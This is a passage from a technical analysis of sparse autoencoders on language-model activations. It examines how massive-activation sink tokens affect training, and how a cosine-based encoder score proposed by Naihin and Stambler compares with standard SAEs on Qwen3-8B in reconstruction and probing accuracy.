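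The table is nearly ideal for a BOS sink, because one entry can hold the whole activation without using any latents. However, the table doesn't change the encoder, so latents still receive very large inputs from the sink and must be trained not to activate on it.

The table handles sinks on other tokens badly, because it has only one entry for a word's first occurrence in a text and all later ones. In LLaMA2-7B, the starting values could even do harm. The first full stop in a text is a sink, including the one in the two-token text used to fill the table, so the entry for full stops would start at half a sink activation. If that sink is 40 times as long as an ordinary activation and a text contains 40 full stops, the other 39 each start with an error of about 20. Their squared errors add up to 15,600 per text, more than the 10,000 from the first token in the running example. Starting the entry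 from the average of later full stops would avoid this.

The same problem is much worse without BOS, because nearly every token then becomes a sink in the text used to fill the table. *Massive activations and why BOS is important* compared starting values computed from the token alone with those computed from BOS followed by the token, using 50 texts of 1,024 tokens. In several models, the values computed with BOS were much closer in direction to the activations in real text.

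### A score with a learned dependence on norm

Naihin and Stambler change how the encoder scores its latents. An ordinary encoder uses an inner product, which is the product of the input's length, the encoder row's length and the cosine between them. Their encoder rescales each row *w_i* to length 1 and raises the input's length to a learned power *a*:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{enc,i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{dec}.$$

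With *a* = 0, the score depends only on direction, and with *a* = 1 it is an inner product again, up to a constant factor. The value of *a* starts at 0 and can move towards 1 during training. The decoder and the loss stay the same.

The scale e^b‖x_c‖^a is necessary because a cosine can't exceed 1. With pure cosines, 80 active latents couldn't reconstruct activations with norms of up to 400, and the SAE had an FVE of 0.009 with 97% of its latents dead. A single learned constant scale raised the FVE to 0.449, but 76% of the latents were still dead. Letting the scale depend on the norm removed most of this problem.

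The exponent *a* is either shared by all latents or set separately for each one as a shared value plus a learned offset. Fully independent exponents failed at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, where about 43,000 of 65,536 latents died within 500 steps. The exponents of some latents rose early, which raised the BatchTopK cut-off, so the other latents were not selected and received no gradient.

At layer 18 the shared exponent settled at 0.258, and the individual ones averaged 0.076, with none above 0.5. A norm 100 times larger therefore multiplies the score by 100^0.258 ≈ 3.3 or 100^0.076 ≈ 1.4. The sink's gradient on the encoder weights is also smaller, about 330 or 140 times an ordinary token's instead of 10,000 times. The table compares the methods in the running example:

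| Method | Sink's share of the loss if the SAE outputs zero | Sink's input to a latent, relative to an ordinary token's |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.7% | 100 |
| Unit norm | 0.1% | 1 |
| Normalized SAE | 90.7% | 100, but the latent's value stays below 1 |
| Reading after normalisation | Depends on the gain | Depends on the gain |
| Lookup table with an exact BOS entry | 0% | 100 |
| Cosine score, *a* = 0.258 | 90.7% | 3.3 |
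| Cosine score, *a* = 0.076 | 90.7% | 1.4 |

The cosine score thus limits competition for slots but leaves the sink's share of the loss as it was.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Naihin and Stambler trained standard and cosine SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens, 65,536 latents and BatchTopK with *k* = 80. The FVE, probing and exponent figures below are averages over three training seeds, except for the top-quartile figures, which come from one seed. The top quartile is the 25% of tokens with the largest norms after subtracting the decoder bias.

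| | Standard | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| FVE on the top quartile | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Exponent *a* | 1 by design | 0.258 | 0.076 on average |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The cosine SAE reconstructs activations equally well overall, but a single latent from it predicts a labelled concept far better. The largest gains are in identifying natural languages (0.644 to 0.992) and programming languages (0.515 to 0.813). Without those two tests, the gain from per-latent exponents is still 9.1 points.

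A simpler variant did nearly as well. It scales the centred input to unit norm, scores latents by cosine similarity and rescales the reconstruction to the input's original norm. It reached 0.783, 11.6 points above the standard SAE, though with only one seed. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a learned exponent.

To explain the gap, Naihin and Stambler paired latents from the two dictionaries that pointed in similar directions and were active on the same tokens. They found 8,661 pairs. The other 55,789 live latents in the standard SAE were unpaired, and 86% of their activations fell on the top quartile. Using only paired latents reduced the probing gap from 14.9 points to 2.0. They concluded that the standard SAE uses most of its dictionary to detect norm and never learns many of the content latents that the cosine SAE finds.

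The reweighting test described earlier closed only 1.9–6.8% of the gap. One version divided each token's loss by its squared norm, which, much like unit-norm scaling, gives a sink no more weight than any other token. In smaller runs of 50 million tokens, this raised the standard SAE's accuracy only from 0.530 to 0.536, compared with 0.648 for the cosine SAE. The sink's dominance of the loss therefore seems to matter little for probing, at least when the sink still affects which latents are selected.

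Another of their experiments, however, is hard to reconcile with the claim about missing latents. They applied the cosine score to a trained standard SAE without changing its weights. Probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with the cosine score. Applying the inner product to the cosine SAE lowered its accuracy to 0.698. Reconstruction got worse both times, so neither hybrid is a usable SAE. But if the standard dictionary lacked the content latents, changing the score couldn't have recovered them. Much of the accuracy gap between the two SAEs seems to arise when the latents' values are computed for the test.

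### Could sinks explain the gap?

Sinks are perhaps 0.1% of tokens, but they can determine the top quartile's averages. The published training recipe lists no token filter or sequence length.

The results suggest that sinks were present in at least some of the data. The unpaired standard latents were active on tokens with an average norm of 9,689, 48 times the average over all sampled tokens. At most 1 token in 48 can have a norm that large, so ordinary members of the top quartile can't account for this average. For the smaller runs, the paper reports an FVE of about 0.72 for SAEs with accuracies of 0.530 and 0.648, but its reweighting test gives the same two accuracies with an FVE of at least 0.97. If these are the same SAEs, a sink holding 89% of the variance would explain the difference.

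Sinks could also produce the 86%. If one token in 1,024 is a sink and activates half of the 55,789 unpaired latents, sinks add an average of 27 activations per token. If the same latents also activate 6 times per ordinary token, spread evenly over the quartiles, 86% of their activations fall in the top quartile, and nearly all of those are on sinks.

The FVE of −184 may have the same cause. If sinks supply almost all of the quartile's variance and the SAE reconstructs them at *r* times their true length, the quartile's FVE is about 1 − (r − 1)². A value of −184 then requires *r* ≈ 14.6, not far from the reported average of 9.5 for the quartile. Naihin and Stambler attribute the contrast with the overall FVE of 0.77 to the top quartile's small variance compared with the overall variance. That can't be enough, because errors that large on typical tokens would still push the overall FVE far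 below zero.

It is less clear whether the SAEs trained on sinks. The smaller runs probably did, since an FVE of 0.97 with sinks included means that the SAE reconstructs them well. The 500-million-token standard SAE looks more like one that never trained on them, because it overshoots them so badly that outputting zero would have given a much smaller error. A change between training and scoring, such as the fixed threshold that replaces the BatchTopK ranking, could also contribute to the overshoot. The SAEBench SAE that Naihin and Stambler used as a reference has the same problem, with an FVE of −136 on the top quartile.

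If the large runs kept sink tokens in training, filtering them out might free slots for ordinary tokens and so close part of the 14.6-point gap. If the runs already filtered out sinks, these tokens could still affect the probing test. The test's labels describe whole texts, so it needs one value per latent for each text. If that value is an average that includes the first token, it could mostly reflect the sink under an inner product and much less under a cosine score. This would fit the score-swapping result.

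Some other difference between the tests also seems to matter. Three standard SAEs with the same listed layer, dictionary size, *k* and 50-million-token budget scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731. That spread is larger than the gap, while scores across the three seeds of the main run varied by only about 0.003.

The main SAEs are public, so a researcher could start without training anything, by removing first tokens and other sinks from the probing data and recomputing the probing scores and quartile figures. If the probing gap mostly disappears, sinks in the test data caused it. If not, the next step is to train both encoders with and without a norm filter, using the same seeds and matching the L0 on ordinary tokens. If the standard SAE catches up only when trained with the filter, sinks had damaged its training. If the gap is the same with the filter, norm differences among ordinary tokens must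 cause it, as Naihin and Stambler believe. I expect sinks to explain nearly all of the −184 and some, but probably not all, of the probing gap.

Sinks may not explain all of the cosine score's benefit, because it also helped under per-token TopK, where sinks can't take other tokens' slots. But in that comparison 91.7% of the standard latents were dead, against 6.1% of the cosine latents, so the two dictionaries differed in more than their response to norm.

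### Limits of the cosine score

The study is a workshop paper at ICML 2026, and its main comparison covers one layer of one model. On Gemma-2-2B, the probing gain was only 3.4 points. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the model's activation vectors having fewer coordinates, since the gain in the Qwen3 family was 5.3 points with 2,048 coordinates, 11.7 with 2,560 and 9.2 with 4,096. Weaker sinks may also explain the small gain, because the norm of Gemma-2-2B's first-token activations is only about 14 times that of ordinary ones.

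The cosine's advantage disappears in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older normalisation that subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. At layer 8 of Pythia-2.8B, the cosine predicted the effect of removing a latent's direction from the model better than the other score did for nearly all latents. At layer 24, it did so for only 40%. The paper's proposed explanation is that subtracting the mean preserves some information about norm. I doubt this, because LayerNorm gives the same output when all coordinates double, just as RMSNorm does.

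On sentiment, the standard SAE scored 0.915, the SAE with per-latent exponents scored 0.880, and the SAE with a shared exponent scored 0.924. The drop to 0.880 may therefore come from the per-latent exponents rather than from cosine scoring in general.

Individual latents were about equally easy to understand in both dictionaries. A language model described each latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, then predicted where else it would be active. Its success rates for the two dictionaries differed by only about two percentage points. Both dictionaries also had clean latents for Python code and French text.
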